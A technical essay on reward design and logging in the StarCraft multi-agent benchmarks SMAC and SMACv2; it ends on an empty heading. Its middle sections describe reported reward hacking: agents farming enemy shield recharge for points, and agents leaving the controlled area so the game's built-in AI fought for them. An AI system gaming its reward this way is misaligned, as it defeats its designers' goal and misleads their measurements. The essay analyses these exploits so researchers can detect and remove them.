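Even a correct log can mislead once its rows are averaged, often because episodes differ in length. Suppose episode A above lasts 20 steps and episode B lasts the full 60 that 3m allows. Both score 27.5, but A earns 1.38 points per step and B only 0.46, so a curve of reward per step would make A look three times as good. *Training Metrics*, the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library RLinf, warns that the library's step reward is hard to read as performance because the library divides it by episode length. It recommends the success rate instead.

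Damage per step is useful once a team wins reliably. On 3m, every victory has an enemy component of 135, so the enemy curve then goes flat and only the speed of the victories can still improve. But damage per step should have its own name and its own plot, next to a curve of episode length.

Battle length causes more trouble in SMACv2, where teams are random. WhiRL notes that too many medivacs, flying units that heal and cannot attack, lead to very long battles. Each Terran unit has a 10% chance of being a medivac, so about 41% of five-unit teams include at least one. Two evaluations of the same policy can therefore differ in average length because they drew different teams. Parallel evaluation can also add bias. If several copies of the game run at once and the script stops after the first 32 battles to finish, the sample includes quick defeats but leaves out long battles. Giving each copy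 a fixed number of battles avoids this.

The damage available also depends on the choice of units, because a marauder has 125 health points and a marine has 45. Shares logged in separate columns are therefore easier to compare than points across battles of different sizes. The tutorial for TorchCraft, a library that connects learning programs to the original StarCraft, recommends a reward made of shares: 1/2 for a win, 1/4 times the share of enemies killed, 1/8 times the share of friendly units that survive, and 1/16 times the share of enemy health removed. Episodes A and B would score 0.21 and 0.19 on this formula, so a total made of shares can still hide the difference between them.

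An average can also match none of the battles it summarizes. If a team fights 16 battles like episode A and hides throughout another 16, it averages 45 points of damage dealt, 67.5 points of health lost, one kill and 1.5 losses per battle. The same averages could come from a team that fights every battle and loses more health than it takes from the enemy. The simplest way to distinguish the two teams is a scatter plot with one dot per battle, damage dealt on one axis and allied health lost on the other. The first team's 32 battles would form two tight clusters with nothing near the average. Separate averages can't show whether two components rise and fall together from battle to battle, which their covariance measures.

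Wins and defeats are the most common mixture. Suppose that on 3m the win rate is 40% and the average enemy component is 108. Since every win contributes 135, the defeats must average

$$\frac{108 - 0.4 \times 135}{0.6} = 90$$

Later in training, the win rate is 60% and the average has risen to 117. The same calculation again gives an average of 90 in defeats, so the whole rise in damage comes from the extra wins. Separate curves for wins and defeats show this without any algebra. On SMACv2, however, the defeats curve may fall even though the team is getting better at everything, because the battles it still loses tend to be the ones with unfavourable units or positions.

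Small changes in a curve may also be due to chance. If damage per battle has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 32 independent battles has a standard error of about 5 points. A rise of 4 points between two evaluations would then be weak evidence of a real change.

The largest differences are often between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In the early SMAC results, COMA, an algorithm that trains the agents' policies with a shared value function, had a mean win rate of 25% when two marines fought one zealot, but the median was 0% and the best run reached 100%. Three runs that always won and nine that never did would produce these figures. Averaging the reward components over those twelve runs would show moderate damage and losses, even if no single run had either.

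Kim and colleagues report each run's results. In the offensive scenario where the enemy starts nearest, three QMIX runs ended with win rates of 0%, 100% and 90.6%. The mean is 63.5%, which isn't close to any of them. They explain that the win rate rises sharply once the agents find the enemy, and that finding it depends on random exploration. Logging the enemy reward separately could test this explanation for the failed run. If that reward stayed at zero, the agents never found anyone to fight, but if it was well above zero, they found the enemy and lost, and the explanation would need to change.

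To limit the effect of outliers, Samvelyan and colleagues recommend plotting the median win rate over more than ten runs, with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. But the medians of reward components don't necessarily add up to the median total. Suppose nobody dies in three runs, with enemy components of 30, 60 and 90 and ally components of 40, 0 and 20. Under the signed reward, the totals are −10, 60 and 70, with a median of 60. But the median enemy component is 60 and the median ally component is 20, which suggests a total of 40. Someone checking the plot might mistake the difference for a bug. Means do add up, so they are better for checking that the components account for the total. A thin line for each run behind the means shows whether any run resembles them.

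## When enemy healing was counted as reward

Careful averaging cannot correct a flawed reward like SMAC's default, which gives the team points when wounded enemies recover. At least two groups of researchers have described agents that kept enemies alive to get more reward.

### Enemies worth keeping alive

Units of the Protoss race have shields as well as health. Nebu's *Game Guide*, on the website of StarCraft's publisher Blizzard, explains that a shield recharges fully if it has enough time. Lost health does not come back by itself.

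In *AI Finds A Way*, Mikayel Samvelyan, the SMAC paper's first author, describes first-hand how agents exploited this. When they could have killed Protoss enemies, they instead let the enemies' shields recover, shot them down again and repeated the cycle. Samvelyan names no map or algorithm and gives no figures.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has curves that seem to show the same behaviour. The paper introduces MA-Trace, an algorithm that trains on many copies of the game at once and mastered every SMAC map except 3s_vs_5z. On that map, three stalkers have to kite five zealots, whose shields have time to recharge while the stalkers run away. In the example run, the team was soon winning almost every battle, but later its return rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable.

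The paper infers from this that the agents were farming the shields, and the arithmetic supports it. A zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, so five zealots are worth 750 points for damage, plus 50 for the kills and 200 for the win. The total of 1,000 is then divided by 50. If no enemy recovers, a win earns exactly 20, and the best possible defeat, with four zealots dead and the fifth on its last point, earns 15.8. The return should therefore fall when a team starts to lose battles it used to win. Under the default reward, it can exceed 20 only if enemies are recovering.

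Not every algorithm learns to farm on this map, where Samvelyan and colleagues reported median win rates of 91% for VDN and 87% for QMIX. MA-Trace may have had more time to find the exploit, because its final runs lasted about 300 million steps, compared with at most ten million in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

### Why recovery pays

SMAC's enemy component goes negative when enemy shields grow back, so over a whole battle the recovery cancels what the team earned for removing them. The usual explanation, that the team can earn the same damage reward again once the shields regrow, leaves out this negative term.

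Enemy healing earns reward because the positive-only reward takes an absolute value, which turns the negative number from healing into a positive one. Suppose an enemy loses 10 points in one step and regains them in another, and nothing else changes. The table gives the reward under three rules. The last column applies a discount of 0.99 per step and assumes the recovery comes ten steps after the hit.

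| Rule | Hit | Recovery | Sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Clipped at zero | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Absolute value (SMAC's default) | +10 | +10 | 20 | 19.04 |

When enemy healing counts as reward, the team earns points both for damaging an enemy's shields and for letting them recharge. On 3s_vs_5z, shooting off one zealot's shields and letting them recharge earns 100 raw points, or 2 after scaling. Doing this twice earns as much as the win bonus.

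The absolute value also makes shooting less attractive while enemies recover. If four wounded zealots regain one point each during a step, doing nothing earns 4. A shot that removes 12 points from a fifth zealot earns 12 − 4 = 8, only 4 more than doing nothing. With a signed sum, the shot would still earn 8 but doing nothing would earn −4, a difference of 12.

Discounting offsets some of the gain from farming. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the 200-point win bonus by ten steps reduces its value by about 19 points, and the rewards for the remaining damage and kills lose value too. Farming therefore increases the return only if the enemies recover fast enough to make up for the delay, which is easier when several are wounded.

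This would have been hard to spot from the papers, because neither describes a reward that would give the 20 points the code gives for the cycle in the table. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a positive reward equal to the damage dealt, which would give 10 points. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SMAC's reward as the sum of the reductions in enemy health, plus bonuses. If a recovery counts as a negative reduction, the cycle receives nothing. That formula also leaves out shields, so, taken literally, it would give no reward for shooting at them.

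### Damage as a potential

Designers often guide learning by adding rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines how these extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In one example, the rider of a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A damage reward clipped at zero has the same loophole, because the team earns reward for damage and loses nothing when the enemy recovers.

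Their solution assigns a number to every state, its potential Φ, and pays only for changes in that number:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

They proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses, as long as the potential is zero once an episode has ended. As before, the intermediate potentials cancel over any stretch of an episode, this time with discounting included. A trip that ends in the state where it began therefore earns exactly as much from the term as staying in that state for the same time.

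SMAC's signed damage reward nearly has this form. Let $D_t$ be the damage standing against the enemy team after step $t$, meaning its starting health and shields minus what it has now. If the potential is $D$, then

$$\text{enemy}_t = D_t - D_{t-1} = (\gamma D_t - D_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,D_t$$

The part in brackets is Ng, Harada and Russell's term. The rest is a kind of interest: at a discount of 0.99, the team earns 1% of the standing damage at every step. If a hit of 10 points stands for ten steps before the enemy recovers, the interest adds up to

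$$10 - 0.99^{10} \times 10 = 10 - 9.04 = 0.96$$

This is the small profit in the first row of the table. It slightly favours hitting an enemy that will recover over not hitting it, but it gives the team no reason to let an enemy recover, because damage earns more the longer it goes unhealed. A team that lets an enemy recover 10 health points and removes them again ten steps later loses 10 in reward and gets back only 9.04.

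SMAC departs further from the theory at the end of the battle. The theory requires a potential of zero there, which would take back everything the team had earned for damage, but SMAC lets the team keep it. The damage reward can therefore favour the wrong policy even where nobody heals. On 3m, a team that always loses with one enemy health point left earns 8.44 per battle, while a team that wins 40% of its battles and does no damage in the others averages 8.0.

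### What SMACv2 changed

Ellis and colleagues write in their supplement that SMACv2 makes one small change to the reward function, to fix a bug in which allies could receive reward for enemy healing. They refer to issue 72 in the SMAC GitHub repository for details. The change is easy to miss because WhiRL's instructions for SMACv2 list only the three major changes.

The supplement doesn't specify what replaced the old rule, and its description fits two different repairs. If SMACv2 uses the signed sum, a cycle of damage and recovery gives zero total reward before discounting, which removes the exploit. If it clips the reward at zero, recovery gives no reward, but the team can still earn reward for shooting off the same shields again. Each cycle would then give half as much reward as under the old rule, so on 3s_vs_5z the team would need four cycles with one zealot, instead of two, to match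 the win bonus.

Clipping seems the more natural guess, because the default setting is supposed to give a reward that is never negative. If the code does clip, the effect depends on where. If it clips the total for the enemy team, recovery by one enemy still offsets damage to another in the same step. If it clips each enemy's change separately, recovery doesn't offset damage, and the reward behaves much like SMAClite's.

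Users can check their own copy with a short script that wounds a Protoss enemy and then makes the agents retreat. On a step when shields recharge and nobody takes damage, the reward is positive if the code takes the absolute value, zero if it clips and negative if it uses the signed sum. A second script could wound one enemy while another recovers, to show whether the clip applies to each enemy or to the total. These tests are worthwhile because enemies of all three races can heal in SMACv2. Protoss shields recharge, Terran medivacs heal teammates and Zerg units slowly regain health.

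### Signed rewards on the original maps

The exploit is easy to derive, but its effect on the many SMAC results obtained with the default reward is harder to estimate. Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence in an appendix, where they trained VDN and QMIX with the original reward and with the signed reward at ally-penalty weights of 0 and 0.5. The choice made little difference on most maps, but the signed rewards gave better results on some. They hypothesize that the absolute value in the original reward may be the reason.

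The runs at a weight of 0 are the better test of the absolute value's effect, because it is then the only difference between the two rewards. At 0.5, agents are also penalized for damage and deaths on their own side, so an improvement could come from the penalty, the missing absolute value or both. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the QTRAN++ algorithm as evidence that the signed reward improves performance.

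If the absolute value is responsible for the improvements, they should appear only on maps where enemies can heal. They should be largest where agents trained on the original reward earned the most from recovery, which a component log would show. On maps where every enemy is a marine, no enemy can recover, so the enemy and death components are never negative and the absolute value has no effect. The original reward and the signed reward at a weight of 0 are then identical at every step, and any gap between their curves must be due to chance.

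The similar results on most maps are reassuring for earlier comparisons of algorithms, but they don't show that the exploit is harmless. Agents may find it only after very long training, or on a map like 3s_vs_5z, where the team has to retreat anyway.

### Curves that would expose the farming

To make farming visible, the log has to separate damage from recovery for each enemy:

$$\text{gross damage}_t = \sum_{i \in \text{enemies}} \max(h_{i,t-1} - h_{i,t},\, 0)$$

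$$\text{recovery}_t = \sum_{i \in \text{enemies}} \max(h_{i,t} - h_{i,t-1},\, 0)$$

Gross damage minus recovery gives net damage, which is SMAC's enemy component.

The next table compares three invented battles on 3s_vs_5z. In one round of farming, the team shoots off all 250 of the five zealots' shield points, then lets the shields recharge fully. For simplicity, damage and recovery never happen in the same step, and the returns are undiscounted.

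| Entry | Clean win | One round of farming, then a win | Two rounds of farming, then time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross damage | 750 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Recovery | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Net damage | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Enemies killed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Return, absolute value | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Return, clipped at zero | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Return, signed with weight 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under the default reward, a clean victory earns the same return as a battle that leaves all five zealots at full strength, even though net damage is 750 in the first and 0 in the second. Net damage doesn't distinguish the clean win from the farmed one, because both end with every zealot dead. Telling them apart requires logging gross damage, which can exceed the enemy team's 750 starting points only if the zealots healed during the battle.

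A return above 20, which Michalski and colleagues noted as a possibility, is the easiest warning sign to check, because every training script already logs the return. But a return of 20 or less does not rule out farming, as the third battle shows, and averaging can hide a return above 20. A farmed win worth 30 and a defeat worth 6 average 18, which looks like the average of a team that wins most of its battles without farming.

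Researchers can also look for negative values of the enemy component if they log it before SMAC takes the absolute value, because a recovery of 5 points and a hit of 5 points look the same afterwards. Plotting the share of the return that comes from steps on which enemies recovered more than they lost would also help. In the three battles, this share is 0%, 17% and 50%.

Enemy recovery alone is weak evidence of an exploit, because a team that kites zealots has to run from them, and the zealots' shields may recharge while it does. It would be much more suspicious if recovery's share of the reward kept growing after the team had learned to win, especially if battles were getting longer and more of them were reaching the time limit. Plotting battle length and the fraction of battles that time out could also help explain the falling win rate in the MA-Trace run, where the stalkers may have run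 out of time or died while farming.

### Agents that left the battlefield

These curves would not have revealed another failure, which Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's creators, describes in *AI Finds A Way*. In early experiments without reward shaping, the reward was rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them fairly well. Samvelyan and colleagues then changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

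*AI Finds A Way* places this after a patch for the shield exploit, but that order is doubtful. Foerster speaks of the first experiments, and without shaping there would have been no damage reward to exploit. If there was an early patch, it didn't fully fix the problem, because MA-Trace agents apparently found the exploit in 2021 and Ellis and colleagues still had to fix a healing bug in SMACv2.

Shield farming made the return and the win rate diverge, which at least gave researchers a reason to investigate. When the built-in AI fights, the damage, kills and victories are real, so the component curves and the win rate improve together. To notice this problem from a log, researchers would need to record the units' positions or whether the game was still carrying out the agents' orders.

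## When killing enemies and sparing allies conflict

The signed reward removes the incentive to farm shields, but any ally-penalty weight above zero creates an incentive to fight less, which is the surest way to lower the ally component. Units usually have to come within the enemy's reach to shoot, so a team that deals damage also takes some.

### What a fight is worth at different weights

Killing an enemy marine on 3m is worth 55 raw points, which offsets the loss of two allied marines if allied losses are weighted at 0.5, or one if they are weighted at 1. The table gives raw totals for several outcomes, assuming every damaged unit died.

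| Outcome on 3m | Positive-only | Signed, weight 0.5 | Signed, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, one ally lost | 365 | 337.5 | 310 |
| Defeat, two enemies killed | 110 | 27.5 | −55 |
| Defeat, one enemy killed | 55 | −27.5 | −110 |
| Defeat, no enemies killed | 0 | −82.5 | −165 |
| No fighting until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the positive-only reward, a team never does worse by fighting than by hiding. At a weight of 0.5, a team that loses the battle has to kill two marines to score more than a team that hides. At a weight of 1, every defeat scores less than hiding.

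Suppose a team loses one marine when it wins and kills one enemy marine when it is defeated. Fighting then earns more reward on average than hiding only if the team wins more than about 8% of its battles when ally losses have a weight of 0.5, or 26% when they have a weight of 1. A team that has just started to learn is unlikely to win that often.

A team that can win should still do so at either weight. When two equal teams of marines fight at a weight of 1, even the narrowest victory, with one survivor on its last health point, earns 211 raw points regardless of team size, while hiding earns nothing. If a team trained at this weight avoids combat on a map it could learn to win, it is earning less reward than it could, and the problem is in how it learned.

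### How agents learn to avoid the best action

Gupta and colleagues attribute such failures to relative overgeneralization, in which agents avoid the best joint action because it brings a penalty whenever a teammate does not take part. In their example game, two agents stand next to a stationary prey, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team receives a reward r if both try to catch it and a penalty p if only one does. The episode ends in either case.

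| | Partner catches | Partner moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent catches | +r | −p |
| Agent moves | −p | 0 |

The best joint action is obviously to catch together. But early in training the partner acts more or less at random, and VDN gives each agent a value for its own action that averages over what the partner does. Let q be the probability that the partner tries to catch. If we ignore future rewards, the two averages are

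$$\text{catch: } qr - (1-q)p \qquad\qquad \text{move: } -qp$$

(VDN also subtracts the partner's average value from both, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Moving looks better than catching when

$$p > \frac{q}{1-2q}\,r$$

With three actions chosen at random, q is one third, and agents learn to avoid catching if p exceeds r. For example, if r is 1 and p is 2, the average reward is −1 for catching and −0.67 for moving. If the partner catches three eighths of the time, p must exceed 1.5r for agents to learn to avoid catching, and at three sevenths it must exceed 3r. Once the partner catches at least half the time, no penalty is large enough to have this effect, because a lone catch is then at least as likely when the agent moves as when it catches.

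The mistake also reinforces itself. Once both agents prefer to move, they try to catch the prey only when they explore. If each acts at random 5% of the time, q falls to about 1.7%, and a penalty of less than 2% of r is enough to keep them away from the prey. If agents expect any positive value from moving and continuing the game, an even smaller penalty is enough.

QMIX has a similar difficulty. Its team value never falls when one agent's value rises, so the action an agent ranks highest must be the best one whatever its partner does, but in this game the best action depends on what the partner does.

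Focus fire in SMAC poses a similar problem. Three marines that attack together can win, but one that attacks alone will probably die, and the signed reward penalizes the whole team for that death. Gupta and colleagues say that the default reward avoids the problem because its designers had QMIX in mind and deliberately left out a penalty for losing allies.

### The predator-prey and StarCraft experiments

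Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in a larger predator-prey game, with six random seeds per method. Eight agents hunt three moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. A capture earns 1 point and requires at least three neighbouring agents to attempt it in the same step. If only one or two try, the team receives the penalty.

With no penalty, both VDN and QMIX solved the task. At a penalty of 0.004, VDN still solved it, but the paper does not list QMIX among the methods that did. Both failed at 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. These penalties are tiny compared with a reward of 1, but failed attempts are far more common than captures. If three agents next to a prey choose at random among their six actions, they incur about 90 penalties for every capture.

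The thresholds from the two-agent game don't carry over, as Gupta and colleagues warn. Repeating the calculation for three agents with six actions each gives a threshold of 1/24, or about 0.042, which is at least five times the penalty at which VDN failed. This simple calculation leaves out attempts by agents alone with the prey, and it ignores the rest of the episode, which continues after a failed attempt.

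Their own method, UneVEn, solved the task at all four penalties. It trains on several versions of the reward at once, with weights drawn at random around the real ones. Some versions are easier, so the agents learn to cooperate in those first. When the agents explore using what they learned there, each agent's partners attempt captures more often, which makes cooperation look better in the real task too.

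In StarCraft, the outcome depended on the ally-penalty weight. At a weight of 0.5, VDN and QMIX won almost 100% of battles on the maps in the comparison, and UneVEn learned slightly more slowly. At a weight of 1, VDN and QMIX failed on many maps, including 8m, one of the benchmark's easy maps. Three newer algorithms, QTRAN, WQMIX and QPLEX, also failed on many maps, although they can represent team values that VDN and QMIX cannot. The better of UneVEn's two versions reliably outperformed all five.

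Relative overgeneralization predicts this pattern, and the narrowest-victory calculation above rules out the simplest alternative explanation on 8m, that hiding is the better policy at that weight. But the evidence consists of win rates, and a team that runs away and a team that fights badly both score 0%. The enemy and ally reward components would be needed to tell whether the failed teams had stopped attacking.

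### A penalty that sometimes helps

Son, Ahn and colleagues (2020) had earlier reported gains from the signed reward in *QTRAN++*. They trained their algorithm and five others on SMAC maps with the ordinary reward and with an added penalty for damage to allies. On some maps, the penalty sped up learning and raised the median win rate of five runs. They conjecture that the penalty gives agents more frequent feedback.

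On the hardest maps with the penalty, however, QMIX agents learned to run away from the enemy without fighting. Agents trained with QTRAN++ fought and won more often. The researchers looked at the agents' behavior, which gives more direct evidence of refusal to fight than a low win rate does.

Son and colleagues don't state the ally-penalty weight, but they probably used 0.5, the default in the SMAC code from which they took their QMIX training settings. If so, a weight of 0.5 is not safe on every map, even though QMIX did well with it on the maps Gupta and colleagues chose. This would fit the break-even figures for 3m, because on a map where a team rarely wins early in training, even a modest penalty can make fighting appear to lose more reward than it gains.

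More frequent feedback may not explain all the gains, because the signed reward also removes the absolute value that rewarded enemy healing.

### Two ways to misread the curves

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on QMIX, points out that good players try to deal as much damage as possible while taking little. A falling ally curve may mean that the team has learned to fight this way, for example by kiting, or that it has stopped fighting.

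The next table shows invented averages for a 3m team at a weight of 1, followed by two ways its behaviour might change. The team wins none of these battles, and again every unit that took damage died.

| Average per battle | Before | Better tactics | Refusal to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies killed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Allies lost | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Enemy component | 63 | 63 | 9 |
| Ally component | 108 | 54 | 54 |
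| Total, signed reward | −55 | 11 | −55 |
| Allies lost per enemy killed | 1.7 | 0.9 | 6.0 |

The ally component halves in both cases, so that curve alone shows the same improvement. The total distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't change when the team gives up fighting, so a researcher watching only the total would miss that the team had gone from killing 1.4 enemies per battle to almost none. A tie like the one between the two earlier battles, worth 27.5 points each, can therefore persist through a whole training run.

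An agent that retreats may be playing well. Wu and colleagues used decision trees to extract rules from recorded battles. Under one rule for 3m, a marine is more likely to move than attack when its health falls below 15, which leaves it able to survive at most two more hits from an enemy marine. If wounded marines return to the fight or draw fire away from the others, the team may still kill as many enemies.

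### Checks on a falling ally curve

The quickest check is to plot the enemy component against allied health lost, with one point for each evaluation during training. The team is fighting better if allied damage falls while enemy damage holds steady or rises, but it is fighting less if both fall. Drawing lines through points with equal totals helps because a team that moves along such a line is exchanging one component for the other. Kills and deaths need their own plot, since their bonuses also count towards the total.

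The same plot can be made for each agent if the log records who dealt the damage. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for the maps 8m and 2s3z (two stalkers and three zealots per side). Their agents spread out across the plot, which they interpret as a division of roles between attackers and front-line units. An agent that deals and takes little damage could also be a lazy agent that leaves the fighting to its teammates. To tell the two apart, one could replace that agent with one that does nothing and see whether the win rate drops.

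Another useful number is allied losses per enemy killed. On maps where every unit is a marine, a trade increases the total if this ratio is below 1 divided by the weight, so the limit is two losses per kill at a weight of 0.5 and one at a weight of 1. The ratio should be total losses divided by total kills across all evaluation battles, because it is undefined for a battle without kills. It should be reported alongside the number of kills, because a team that kills one enemy from a safe distance and then hides has a perfect ratio of zero.

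Neither check shows whether the penalty caused the change. To find out, researchers have to retrain the team at several penalty weights, with several seeds for each. If the team attacks at 0 and 0.5 but stays away at 1, the penalty is the likely cause. If it stays away at every weight, something else is wrong. Researchers could also take a team that wins at 0.5 and continue its training at 1. If it keeps winning while teams trained at 1 from the start never attack, the problem is that training at 1 from the start doesn't find the winning policy. Raising the penalty gradually might then help, as it has in a simulated walking task.

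Returns at different weights are not comparable, even for the same task. Gupta and colleagues trained UneVEn agents with a penalty of 0.004, then tested them on much higher penalties. The agents could adjust without retraining because UneVEn predicts the rewarded events separately from their weights. Their return was 2.65 at a penalty of 0.2 and 1.8 at a penalty of 1. Catching all three prey earns 3 points, so subtracting the return from 3 and dividing by the penalty gives the number of failed attempts per episode, which was 1.75 in the first test and about 1.2 in the second. The agents made fewer mistakes in the second test, but their return was about a third lower.

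### Keeping the components as a vector

Choosing a weight before training settles how many allied marines an enemy marine is worth. Multi-objective learning postpones that decision. The environment returns a separate reward for each objective, and researchers compare policies on all of them. The Farama Foundation's *An API standard for multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning (MOMARL)* explains that environments in its MOMAland library, which cover a range of multi-agent tasks, return these rewards as arrays.

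*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) gives the standard definitions. One joint policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of returns from policies that no other policy dominates. In the table of invented 3m teams, the team with better tactics dominates both of the others. The original team and the one that refuses to fight don't dominate each other, because one kills more enemies and the other loses fewer allies. Their totals are equal only at a weight of 1. At 0.5, the original team would score 11 and the other −22.

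The version of this idea closest to SMAC is MOSMAC, which Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2025), in *MOSMAC*, built on StarCraft II. The team wins by occupying a position that enemy units guard. There are three objectives:

- combat, which rewards damage to enemies and kills;
- safety, which penalizes damage to allies and allied deaths;
- navigation, which rewards getting closer to the position.

Kills and allied deaths therefore go into separate objectives and can't cancel out, as they can in SMAC's death component.

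Geng and colleagues trained nine algorithms, mostly on an equally weighted sum of the objectives. The next table shows results for four of them on 12t, a map with 12 siege tanks on each side. IPPO is a version of MAPPO in which each agent learns independently. The last column is the hypervolume, a common multi-objective score that measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of solutions dominates, starting from a fixed reference point.

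| Algorithm | Win rate, combat and navigation | Win rate, with safety added | Hypervolume, with safety added |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 88% | 12% | 191,807 |
| VDN | 83% | 88% | 180,735 |
| IPPO | 22% | 73% | 278,112 |
| MAPPO | 0% | 64% | 235,513 |

Adding the safety objective severely reduced QMIX's win rate but helped the other three algorithms. Relative overgeneralization does not easily explain QMIX's drop, because VDN should suffer from it as well, yet VDN did slightly better than before. Adding safety also reduced the weights on combat and navigation from a half to a third each, which made those rewards smaller compared with the reward for winning. Still, the results show that the effect of a penalty for allied losses can depend on the algorithm, so generalizing from QMIX alone would be unwise.

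During development, Geng and colleagues tried safety and navigation without combat, but the agents got too little useful feedback to learn. They also trained QMIX on 12t with five different weightings of combat and navigation, and recorded the win rate, enemies destroyed and battle length. Agents won far less often when either objective had all the weight. The best results came from favouring navigation over combat, which makes sense when winning means occupying a position.

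The outer-loop approach trains a separate policy for each set of weights. Wang and colleagues call it impractical because every new preference requires another training run. Several methods instead train one policy or value function that takes the weights as an input. Xia and Herrmann cite MO-MIX, which extends QMIX's value decomposition to do this. *MOMA-AC* (2025) presents a preference-driven method for tasks with continuous actions and reports significantly better results than outer-loop training in simulated locomotion.

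In other recent work, Wang and colleagues let agents on the same team pursue different mixtures of objectives. They keep a sparse reward for winning separate from the other objectives, and a planner learns how much weight each agent should give each objective. With three seeds, their method won 87% of battles on 8m and MAPPO won 80%, but MAPPO's results varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance. On 3m, both methods won 97% of battles, but their method's average reward was 1.11 and MAPPO's was 0.29. That average covers all agents and objectives, so it doesn't show which objective accounts for the difference in reward.

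Xia and Herrmann's method estimates each agent's contribution to each objective by comparing its action with others it could have taken, while keeping its teammates' actions the same. This splits credit by both component and agent. In a simple particle simulation, the method found better sets of trade-offs than the methods they compared it with.

A weighted sum can also miss some trade-offs. Suppose one policy kills ten enemies and saves no allies, a second kills none and saves ten, and a third kills four and saves four. No policy dominates another. If the two weights add to 1, the third policy always scores 4, and at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. A search over weights would therefore never choose the third policy, even if the user needs some kills and some survivors in every battle.

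### When a single sum is enough

This extra work is worthwhile only if someone wants to choose between trade-offs. In *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, Dixit and Tumer (2026) define success as finding a set of teams with different trade-offs, and note that priorities may change after training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that "cautious generals" may want a policy that puts more value on allied lives. In SMAC, though, researchers usually compare algorithms by win rate, which ignores allied losses.

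When only winning matters, there is a good case for adding the rewards into a single sum. Geng and colleagues point out that if the rule for combining objectives is known before training, the problem becomes a single-objective one that standard algorithms can handle. The ally component is then just a training aid, and researchers can pick whichever weight leads to the most wins.

Multi-objective scores can even mislead for this purpose. In the 12t results with safety added, QMIX has a higher hypervolume than VDN, although QMIX won 12% of its battles and VDN won 88%. The Pareto front may also include a team that never fights. Such a team loses no units, so only a policy that also loses none can dominate it, and on a hard map there may be no policy that kills enemies without losses.

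## Measuring how much a component affects behaviour

A plot of enemy damage against allied losses shows the results of a team's battles, but not which of the two influences the agents' actions. Even the component with the largest logged values can have no effect on the agents' decisions.

### Size and effect

In the extreme case, a component gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Many simulated walking tasks include a fixed bonus for every time step the robot stays upright. If all episodes had the same length, this bonus would add the same amount to every return, and the agent would learn the same behaviour without it. The bonus affects learning only because a fall ends the episode and so reduces the total bonus.

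Most components are less extreme. Suppose a marine on 3m can attack or retreat, and for each action we have predicted every component's total over the rest of the battle. The numbers below are invented and use the signed reward at a weight of 1.

| Predicted for the rest of the battle | Attack | Retreat | Attack minus retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy component | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Death component | 12 | 9 | +3 |
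| Ally component, subtracted | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Total | 52 | 59 | −7 |

A component's effect on a decision depends on how much it changes from one action to the other. The enemy component is by far the largest, but it hardly differs between the two actions. Without it, the marine would still retreat, because retreating would score 1 and attacking −8. Without the ally component, the marine would attack, because attacking would score 72 and retreating 67.

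The amounts in the reward settings can also mislead about how much each component affects behaviour. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with rewards of 1 point per normal pill, 5 per power pill and 20 to 160 per ghost eaten. The agent concentrated on normal pills, the least valuable item, because the maze holds so many of them.

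### Components that cancel

One might try to measure a component's importance by how much it varies from battle to battle. The variance of a sum depends on more than the variances of its parts:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k c_k\Big) = \sum_k \text{Var}(c_k) + 2\sum_{j<k} \text{Cov}(c_j, c_k)$$

Two components have a positive covariance if they tend to be high in the same battles. Enemy and ally damage usually do, since a team that fights more also gets shot at more. The signed reward subtracts the ally component, so this covariance lowers the variance of the total.

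Take four battles on 3m, again at a weight of 1, in which nobody dies before time runs out.

| Battle | Enemy component | Ally component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| Second | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Third | 90 | 96 | −6 |
| Fourth | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Variance | 1,125 | 981 | 36 |

The covariance is 1,035, so the variance of the total is 1,125 + 981 − 2 × 1,035 = 36. Damage to enemies quadruples between the first battle and the fourth, while the total stays within 6 points of zero.

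Each component's share of the total's variance, which is 36, is its covariance with the total divided by that variance. The enemy component's share is 250% and the ally component's is −150%. These shares add up to 100%, but they are no use for ranking the two components.

Variance across battles would be misleading even if nothing cancelled, because it includes variation that no action can change. In SMACv2, for example, the enemy component varies partly because the game draws different units for each battle. The relevant variation is between actions in the same situation, as in the marine's table, and measuring it requires predictions.

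### Learning a value for each component

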